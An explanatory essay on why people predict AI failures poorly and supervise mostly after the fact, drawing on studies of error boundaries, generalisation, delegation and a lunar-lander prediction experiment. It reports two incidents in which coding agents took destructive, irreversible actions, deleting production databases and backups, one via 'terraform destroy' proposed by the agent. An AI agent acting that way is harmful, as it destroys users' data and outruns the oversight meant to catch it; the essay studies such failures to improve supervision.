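# Predicting when AI systems will fail, and why human supervision tends to come after the failure

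## What supervising an AI system involves

Supervising an AI system means watching what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. The supervisor may be a trained operator or an ordinary user who has given a job to an AI agent, a system that works through several steps using tools, for example by running code or using a browser. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by how far it makes harm rarer and less severe. They mean oversight by people whom an organisation has assigned to the role, as the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An ordinary user does much the same work without the assignment. Either kind of supervisor can prevent harm only by foreseeing a failure or noticing it in time to act. A failure here is an outcome that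 does not meet the task's requirements or that causes harm the user did not ask for.

On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, he saw a long list of new resources, which confused him because the infrastructure already existed. He stopped the run, learned that Terraform was working from an empty record, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just created.

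While the agent did so, he copied the old Terraform folder across. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the new state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. This looked logical to him, so he let it run. He then checked the course platform and found it down. The command had deleted the database, with two and a half years of student work, as well as the network, the servers and the automatic backups he had counted on. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

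Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev also said that he had run the agent in a mode that let it act without asking for permission, and that he "was confident it wouldn't touch production".

The case fits the claims that people are poor at predicting when an AI system will fail and that they do most of their supervising after it has failed. Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it, and he still expected the command to leave the live platform intact. He added most of his safeguards after the loss. But earlier that evening he had stopped a run midway because its output looked wrong, so he could also catch a failure in progress. One incident doesn't show how often people manage that, or that poor prediction is why supervision comes late. People also pay less attention when a machine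 does the work, and some supervision may be meant to correct failures after they happen.

### Sheridan's five steps

Engineers called this kind of work supervisory control long before AI agents existed. From time to time, a person gives a computer commands and receives reports from it, and the computer runs the process continuously in between. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles in the 1970s, divided the supervisor's job into five steps, which *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors the computer's actions for failures, intervenes when the goal is reached or an emergency arises, and learns from the experience.

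Grigorev went through all five. At the planning stage, he put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised a separate one. As a result, a command meant for something else could affect the live database. His instructions were sound. According to the interview, he told the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. While monitoring the agent, he noticed the long list of resources but missed the unpacked archive. He intervened once, but not later at the decisive moment. He put what he learned into new rules. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands, the database has deletion protection, and a nightly job restores a backup to check that it works.

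Supervisors start predicting well before they monitor the agent. When they plan a task, they guess what the agent will handle well, and when they write instructions, they guess what it would get wrong without them. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan lists a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. Grigorev correctly diagnosed that the state file was missing, but this did not help him foresee the next failure, which the file's return caused.

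### Approval, veto and report

How much a supervisor can do about an action depends on when they can intervene. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranks automation on ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer deciding everything, including whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 to 7 matter most for AI agents. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person what it will do, with plenty of time to stop it, and proceeds unless they object. At level 7, it does the whole job and reports afterwards.

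If the person does nothing, the action stays blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Level 6 therefore depends heavily on the person having "plenty of time". *Automation*, a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the same level as giving the user only a limited time to veto, which can be too short. Grigorev's first run showed about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six, and the agent was already creating them while he was still taking in the number.

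Grigorev's two accounts of the destroy command put it on different levels. In the newsletter, he saw the proposal and did not stop it, which is level 6. In the interview, he seems to have agreed to it, which is level 5. The result would have been the same at either level, because the only safeguard was his belief about what the command would delete. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action, which rules out all three levels. Grigorev's new rule has much the same effect, since the agent drafts a plan, and he reads it and runs the commands himself.

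The scale has many critics. Tsamados and colleagues report concerns that it lacks empirical validation, and they note that Sheridan considered it a rudimentary way of thinking and never meant it as a guideline. It is also awkward to apply to a system that moves between levels within an evening. But it is still useful as a set of names for the moments when a person can step in.

Supervision can happen before, during or after an action. Proactive intervention means stopping, correcting or redirecting a system before the failure takes effect, while retrospective supervision means checking and correcting after the system has acted or finished. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "control", which operates before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures, and "oversight", which often comes afterwards and works through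 detection, repair and incentives.

Whether a check is a control or a repair after the fact depends on what one counts as the action. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where an inspector checks products after they are made and before customers receive them. An analyst can describe the inspection as a repair to a finished process or as a control inside a larger one. The same is true when a programmer reads an agent's finished code before releasing it, because the run is over but the code has not yet harmed users. Over a longer period, reviewing past failures can also prevent future ones. Gaube and colleagues treat this review as a separate layer, in which developers study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

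### Predicting and explaining

A supervisor who has to approve an action needs to know what will happen, which is different from knowing how the system works. Predictability is how accurately a person can say beforehand whether a system will succeed or fail. Explainability is how well a person can understand why the system behaves as it does. The FAA standard has a separate rule for each. It requires automated systems to behave predictably, so that users know what to expect and can recognise a malfunction. It also recommends that systems be easy to understand, which helps users detect improper operation and diagnose the fault.

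A person can predict a failure without understanding its cause. A user who has seen an agent mangle a certain kind of spreadsheet a dozen times can forecast the next failure, and an experimenter can ask people whether a simulated lunar lander will crash without asking how its controller works. Grigorev, by contrast, understood what the destroy command does and could explain the whole loss afterwards, but he didn't foresee it because he was missing one fact about the folder in which the command was about to run.

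Manheim and Homewood treat understanding as a condition of meaningful oversight, because reviewers who do not understand a type of failure will not find it, however often they look. They doubt that real-time oversight of code changes made by language models means much in complex systems, where even the developers often do not know what a change will affect. Their argument is strong for diagnosis and repair, which require knowing the cause of a failure, but weaker for forecasts, which only have to match outcomes. Experiments are needed to determine whether an explanation also improves a person's forecasts. An explanation that raised confidence without raising accuracy would make supervision worse.

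### Measuring how well people predict

Signal detection theory is one way to measure prediction. Psychologists developed its measures for tasks in which a person must tell two kinds of things apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

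Supervising an AI system involves telling its failures from its successes. The hit rate is the share of failures that a person predicts or catches. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the person wrongly marks as failures. These two rates fully describe the person's performance because, as Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* explains, the miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct rejection rate is one minus the false alarm rate.

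The table gives invented figures for two supervisors who each judge the same 1,000 runs. Of these, 50 fail, so the base rate (the share of runs that fail) is 5%. Supervisor A has some skill, while Supervisor B marks 20 runs at random.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures marked as failures (of 50) | 30 | 1 |
| Successes marked as failures (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.02 |
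| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 93.2% |

The random marker scores higher on accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. A third person who never predicted a failure would score 95% and prevent no failures. When failures are rare, someone can get most judgments right by never predicting one.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") avoids this. A University of Birmingham handout gives the formula:

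d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Supervisor A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is the difference, 1.53. For Supervisor B, the two rates are equal, so d′ is zero. In the model behind the formula, every run leaves the supervisor with some degree of suspicion, failures arouse more on average, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. The standard version assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for failures and successes.

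Besides this ability, each supervisor has a threshold, the degree of suspicion at which they call a run a failure. If Supervisor A became more cautious and caught 90% of failures with the same d′, the false alarm rate would rise to 40%. The supervisor would mark 380 good runs as bad, and accuracy would fall to 61.5%, even though they were no worse at telling failures from successes. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with a false alarm. Stopping many harmless commands makes sense if it saves a database, but much less sense if it only prevents a misspelt heading.

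The reliability of a warning also depends on the base rate. In the table, 30 of the 125 runs that Supervisor A marks as failures actually fail, or 24%. If only 50 runs in 10,000 failed, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would produce about 1,025 warnings, and fewer than 3% of them would be correct. According to the FAA standard, even a very sensitive alarm system gives mostly false alarms when the event is improbable, and users then tend to ignore the alarms or turn them off. Experiments that use equal numbers of failures and successes can hide this problem. Supervisor A would score 75% in such a test and Supervisor B 50%, but neither score would indicate how many false warnings to expect in practice.

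### The timing condition

A correct judgment prevents nothing if it comes too late. Counting from the moment an agent begins a harmful action, a supervisor can prevent the harm only if

time to a visible cue + time to notice it + time to act < time until the action takes effect.

Manheim and Homewood write that whether a person can intervene in real time depends on how quickly the system acts and harm occurs, compared with human attention and reaction time. A car's fuel injection is too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance.

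Coding agents can also act too fast for a supervisor to stop them. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. If a sign of trouble had appeared on screen after two seconds, a supervisor who needed six seconds to notice and understand it, and two more to stop the agent, would have been one second too late.

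Grigorev met the condition the first time but not the second. Creating cloud resources takes a while and does little damage, so he was able to read the list, become suspicious and cancel the run when only some of the duplicates had been created. Before the deletion, he missed an early cue, the unpacking of the archive. He noticed a problem only when the website was down, after the deletion had taken effect.

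Supervisors can also gain time by delaying or preventing permanent damage. Deletion protection adds a step before the damage, and an independent backup turns a permanent loss into an interruption. An approval step holds the action back until a person answers. That person must decide from the proposal alone, before the action has produced any sign of trouble, so approval depends on predicting a failure rather than reacting to one.

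With a good forecast, a supervisor can act without waiting for a cue, by refusing the action, restricting the agent's access or watching the risky step closely. But acting on forecasts also interferes with runs that would have succeeded, and the false alarm rate determines how often. If Supervisor A in the table stopped every run that looked likely to fail, they would stop 95 successful runs along with 30 failures, and miss another 20 failures.

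## Deciding which tasks to hand to an AI system

To decide which tasks to give an AI system, a supervisor needs to know where it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. One of their examples is a program that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If the program were always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else, a doctor who knew this could ignore its advice for those patients and follow it for the rest.

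The doctor may misjudge where the program succeeds, and so accept bad advice or discard good advice. Bansal and colleagues write the true boundary between success and failure as a function f, which assigns "true" or "false" to each input x and the system's answer to it. The user's mental model is a second function m, which does the same using only x′, the features that the user can see. If the program relies on a test result that the doctor never sees, two patients can look identical to the doctor even though the program is right about one and wrong about the other.

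### Learning where a system fails

Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn an error boundary, using a simulated AI called Marvin. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct answer. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and the button paid nothing. At these rates, accepting paid off only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

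When the AI system Marvin failed on only one simple kind of object, workers learned when to distrust it. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. This worker first learned to distrust its answers for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually rejected its answers for small circles of any colour. Workers earned less when the failures took longer to describe, such as "red squares and small circles", and when the objects had more visible features.

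Workers had the most trouble when Marvin's failures were scattered. In one version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and on 15% of those outside it. The best policy was still to accept every answer outside the boundary, which earned an average of one cent per answer. But only about half the workers chose correctly, and they hardly improved with practice, even though Bansal and colleagues had dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers from the data. When Marvin failed only inside the boundary, the share who chose correctly rose towards 100%.

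### Generalising from one answer to another

Marvin's workers saw the same few kinds of object again and again. Someone who uses a language model has to guess from a few answers how it will handle a different kind of question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalization function. Let b(x | f) be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees how the model answers another question, x′. The generalization function gives the new belief, b(x | x′, f), and the change in belief is

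Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

These beliefs affect how well the model performs in use. A benchmark scores every model on the same questions, but a user picks the questions, for example by delegating only those on which they think the model will probably succeed. If h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's performance in use is

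Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

A more capable model can do worse in use if its abilities lead people to give it questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, in which case it gets a third of them wrong.

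To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples on 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw an answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that did. The revisions were predictable enough that BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple method that ignored the text. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

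One of their examples shows how a success on a harder question can mislead people about an easier one. Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about a household that saves $10 of every extra $100 it receives. The question tests whether someone can tell the share of extra income that the household spends, 90%, from the share of its whole income that it spends, 80%. Respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model could also work out this sum:

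((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The first bracket is 8 − 5 = 3 and the second is 1 − 7 = −6, so the answer is −3. Llama-2 got it wrong. Someone who understands marginal spending can nearly always do this sum with a little care, so it would have been reasonable to infer one ability from the other in a person.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When each wrong answer counted 99 times as much, to represent a user who delegates only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind Alpaca, a much smaller model, with 0.392. They conclude that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the cases that people choose for them.

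This conclusion rests on a small gap. With such heavy weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people were predicted to give those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The score also doesn't account for the number of wrong answers, and larger models generally give fewer, so a user could be slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's failures and still encounter fewer of them.

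*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes how overconfidence in an AI system could cancel out the gains from a better one. In its mathematical model, a worker divides limited time among projects done jointly with an AI. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over a certain range, a larger AI system lowers total output. A worker who underrates it still benefits from a larger system, but more slowly. The paper includes no experiment, so it is unclear how often real workplaces fall into that range.

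### Letting one task colour another

People also have expectations about AI in general. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The AI partners were language models chosen to be about as accurate in each topic as the human partners. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person by only 0.8.

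The other participants learned the true scores after every set. They corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people see an AI as having one general ability or several separate ones. They analysed both the scores participants expected and the real scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on ability minus difficulty. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted best, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. After the first round with a low-scoring AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though those for mathematics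 and video games were already too low.

Something similar happens when people decide what to delegate. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 participants forecast how much water two invented crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. They received a useful hint about one crop and had to work out the other themselves. They saw the AI's errors on both crops in 20 example rounds and 10 practice rounds. In 10 paid rounds, they then chose between their own forecast and the AI's, separately for each crop.

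The AI made the best possible forecasts for both crops for some participants, but had a systematic error on one crop for others. That error should not have affected how much they delegated for the other crop, which the AI still forecast as well as possible. The table gives the share of forecasts participants delegated for the crop the AI handled well. Random variation in the crops' needs was either small and constant or large and rare.

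| Crop the AI forecasts well | Random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (with hint) | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy (with hint) | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard (no hint) | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard (no hint) | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

Almost everyone would have earned more by delegating all these forecasts. For the easy crop, the AI's errors elsewhere made people delegate even less. For the hard crop, one difference was too small to rule out chance. In the other comparison, people delegated more when the AI made errors elsewhere, which surprised Erlei and colleagues. In that condition, participants had more confidence in the AI's hard-crop forecasts when it did badly on the easy crop.

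A correct belief did not always lead to a good decision either. When the variation was large and rare, the AI's failures on the hard crop did not significantly change how accurate participants thought it was on the easy one, but participants still delegated less. Both tasks were about irrigation, which may have led participants to treat them as a single skill. If the tasks were less similar, failures on one might have less effect on delegation of the other.

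### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people take what is hard for humans as a guide to what is hard for AI. They call this human projection and express it as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). They also assume that people think of an AI as having one underlying ability. A success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. This works well for school pupils, and the designers of standardised tests make the same assumption. It misleads people when an AI's failures follow a different order.

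To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version). People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems however hard people found them, much like the scattered errors that Marvin's workers could not learn. They then asked 911 participants to estimate ChatGPT's chance of success on individual problems. The average estimate was 80%, very close to the actual rate, but participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. A supervisor with these beliefs would check the hard problems too much and the easy ones too little.

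Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one other problem. As the theory predicts, a success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The effect of difficulty was about half as strong for failures as for successes.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects these beliefs. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66% of both grade-school and high-school problems, while people succeeded on 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. At the end, participants chose whether a person or the AI would do 10 problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to a person and the high-school problems to the AI.

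Some participants saw the AI as "Morgan", with a name and a humanlike presentation, while others saw it as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every task, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Only 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group. The groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people who saw the black box also over-delegated less, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to confusion about which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

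Their theory predicts that someone who projects completely will give the AI either everything or nothing. In both groups of the second sample, however, most participants divided the work correctly. They could learn a counterintuitive boundary, at least when the researchers had sorted the problems into two labelled kinds and showed them the result of every choice. Giving the AI all 20 problems was also a fairly small mistake. It would yield about 13.2 successes on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving them all to people.

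In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the stranger mistakes turned some parents away from a useful tool.

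### An experiment in which easy failures mattered little

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. They preregistered their hypotheses, then showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid 50 cents.

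More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But the main hypothesis about difficulty failed. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The researchers had also expected this gap to grow when there were several errors, but it did not. Their last hypothesis, that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two additional errors on hard ones, held in one of two comparisons.

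Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike pattern of failure if they can see it clearly. In this experiment the pattern was easy to see, because all the errors fell at one end of the scale. The result is also compatible with projection. Errors on easy diagrams reduced participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on hard diagrams did. And the hypothesis was about the average bid across all the new diagrams, so testing it could not show whether people bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which would be a sensible response to failures on simple ones.

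Participants also seem to have adjusted their bids too little for the tool's error rate. If the tool fails half the time instead of a tenth of the time, a chance to win 50 cents is worth 20 cents less, but the average bid fell by only about 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted from the start that they would succeed, which could explain part of the gap.

### Human difficulty and newer models

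These experiments used simulated errors or models that are now old. Projection misleads people more when the difficulty of a task for humans is a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it, and this varies between models. Anthis and colleagues cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) among the evidence that language models can fail at things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a common word or answering a reworded riddle.

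More recent tests show that human difficulty can still help predict where AI systems will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with human judgments on Dutch word puzzles. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, solved 79% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct, but only 31% of those for which all three were wrong. In image recognition, darkness, blur and partly hidden objects cause trouble for both people and machines. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people could often predict an AI's mistakes with images, though the AI sometimes behaved in ways they did not expect.

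Human difficulty with a task is a worse reason to withhold it from the strongest models than from weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. Someone who withheld these puzzles because they looked too hard would have lost most of the benefit of using the model.

Longer reasoning may be one reason for the change. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with increasing amounts of reasoning. With more reasoning, the model solved more of the problems that people find hard, and the difficulty of a problem for people became a less accurate guide to its difficulty for the model. The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, whether or not it was likely to fail on them. A user who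 treats long reasoning as a warning sign could therefore check correct answers and overlook mistakes.

*KCSAT-ML* (2026) covers ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and the error rates of the students who took it. Extra reasoning changed both how many questions the models got right and which ones. The extent to which questions that were hard for students were also hard for the models differed between model families. A rule learned from one model may therefore fail with another. None of these tests asked people to predict the newer models' failures, so they cannot show whether users have adjusted their expectations.

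### Testing a system before relying on it

Someone deciding what to delegate can divide the work into types, write down how often they expect the system to succeed at each, and then test it on a sample. Suppose an office manager expects an agent to succeed at 95% of date conversions in spreadsheets and 60% of draft budgets, but trials show 80% and 75%. Without the trials, the manager would have left the date conversions unchecked and rewritten budgets that were fine. Keeping separate records for each type also makes a failure in one less likely to affect decisions about another, as it did with the irrigation forecasts.

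The sample should include plenty of easy cases, because people tend to overrate AI on them and have the least reason to check them. It also helps to reword these cases and add irrelevant details. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings were otherwise of little use in predicting whether they would succeed, so asking a model what it is good at is a poor substitute for testing it.

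A surprising failure is a reason to test more cases of the same type. It is weak evidence about unrelated tasks. The parents who gave up on Dewey after a strange answer probably read too much into that answer.

The amount of testing needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. If an accepted success gains G and an accepted failure loses L, delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above L / (G + L). For Marvin's workers, this threshold was 16 / 20, or 80%. If a failure loses 99 times as much as a success gains, the threshold is 99%. Twenty trials without a failure are far too few to show that a system meets it, because a system that fails 14% of the time would still pass all twenty about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. Few people will test an agent that many times before giving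 it access to a database, so they also need safeguards that limit the damage, such as the deletion protection that Grigorev added.

Users also need to repeat the tests when the system changes. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an update made an AI more accurate but lowered the joint performance of people and AI, because the new version failed on cases that users had learned to trust. Rerunning the old test cases after each update can reveal such failures before the user relies on the new version. The test results give only a failure rate for each type of task, so a supervisor who wants to know whether a particular run will fail needs evidence from that run.

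## Predicting whether a run in progress will fail

A supervisor watching a run can use what the system has done so far to predict whether the run will succeed. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, measured how well people do this. They showed students the first part of a spacecraft landing in a video game, flown by an AI or by a person, and asked whether it would succeed. On the AI's landings, the students were right slightly less often than if they had always answered "success".

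### The lunar lander experiment

In the game, the pilot fires a main engine and side engines to land a spacecraft between two flags before time runs out. The AI pilot was a neural network that had learned by trial and error over many games. The 119 students came to a laboratory at ETH Zurich in June 2022, and the game was new to most of them.

The students began by watching a few successful and failed landings and playing 30 rounds themselves, with the result shown after each. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the students guessed how the landing had ended, without being told whether they were right. The experimenters later drew one landing from each set of 20 and paid 8 Swiss francs for each of the two that a student had guessed correctly. Finally, the students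 estimated how many of their 20 guesses about each pilot had been right, and earned a little more if they came within one of the true number.

Some students saw on screen who was flying, while the others did not know. Kandul and colleagues chose recordings in which both pilots did equally well and 60% of the landings succeeded. The table gives the share of successes and failures that students predicted correctly. The last two columns are calculations from the published figures.

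| Pilot | Students knew who was flying | Successes predicted | Failures predicted | All guesses correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% | 0.40 |
| Human | Yes | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 0.93 |
| AI | No | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 0.41 |
| Human | No | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% | 0.82 |

Students predicted the human's landings better in every comparison, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the four gaps (p < 0.01). When they knew that the AI was flying, they foresaw 54.2% of its failures, so the hit rate was 0.542. They also wrongly expected 38.4% of its successful landings to fail, which is the false alarm rate. Their overall accuracy was

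0.6 × 61.6% + 0.4 × 54.2% = 58.6%,

and the measure of how well they told failures from successes was

d′ = z(0.542) − z(0.384) = 0.105 + 0.295 = 0.40.

Kandul and colleagues compare the students with a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, and the students beat that for both pilots. But always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. None of the students did this, and on the AI's landings they did slightly worse than 60% by trying to pick out the failures. Among 20 AI landings, a typical student would have predicted about nine failures. Four of these predictions would have been correct, and the student would have missed nearly four other failures.

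A different threshold would hardly have helped the students. Under the standard model behind d′, a person with a d′ of 0.40 who chose the best possible threshold for this game would get about 62% right. The same calculation gives about 69% for the human pilot. The students could see some signs of trouble in the AI's landings, but too few to do much better than if they had ignored them. These values of d′ come from averages over all the students, so if individuals had different thresholds, the typical student's d′ would be somewhat higher.

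### Confidence and skill

The students did not notice that the AI was harder to predict. On average, they thought they had predicted both pilots equally well. Their estimates of their own accuracy were close to the truth for the AI's landings and slightly too low for the human's, so as a group they were not overconfident about the AI. Someone who has supervised people for years and then starts to supervise an AI could likewise fail to notice that their judgment had become less reliable.

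Students who were better at landing were more confident in their guesses, but their guesses were not detectably more accurate for either pilot. For each additional 10 percentage points in their own landing success rate, students' estimates of their share of correct guesses were about 2 points higher. This counts against training supervisors only to do the job themselves, because practice could make them more confident in their forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate.

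Expert pilots might still predict landings better than these students did, because the experiment included few skilled players. The game was so hard that students landed only about 10% of their attempts, and most never landed at all. Kandul and colleagues also measured students' existing skill and did not train some more than others.

### How the AI flew

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in flying style. People usually tried to steady the spacecraft over the middle of the screen and then lower it between the flags. The AI tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide the craft along the ground to the centre, though nobody had programmed it to do this. A student who had practised only steadying the craft might not be able to tell, halfway through a slide, whether it was going well.

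The two information conditions give this explanation some support. The gap remained when students did not know who was flying, whereas it should have disappeared if their beliefs about AI had caused it. Students also gave more false alarms and caught fewer of the AI's failures, as one would expect if they could not tell a good slide from a bad one. If the slides had simply looked alarming, students would have expected more of the AI's landings to fail, and so would have caught more failures as well as giving more false alarms.

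But the experiment compared only one AI with one human operator and did not vary how either of them flew. Alternatively, the outcome of an AI landing may have depended more on the final slide, which the recordings cut off. The first part would then have contained less information about the outcome, and even an expert in the AI's style would have struggled to predict it. Testing a second AI that had learned to land as people do, or a human pilot who slid the craft, would help to separate these explanations.

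The result also comes from a single game and from students who had known it for less than an hour. The students did not find out how each run ended, as a supervisor at work usually would. Missed failures and false alarms counted equally against them, whereas a real supervisor may have far more to lose from a missed failure. Kandul and colleagues expect supervisors to concentrate on catching mistakes when an AI rarely makes them. The AI in the experiment failed in 40% of the landings shown, so the result is weak evidence about that situation.

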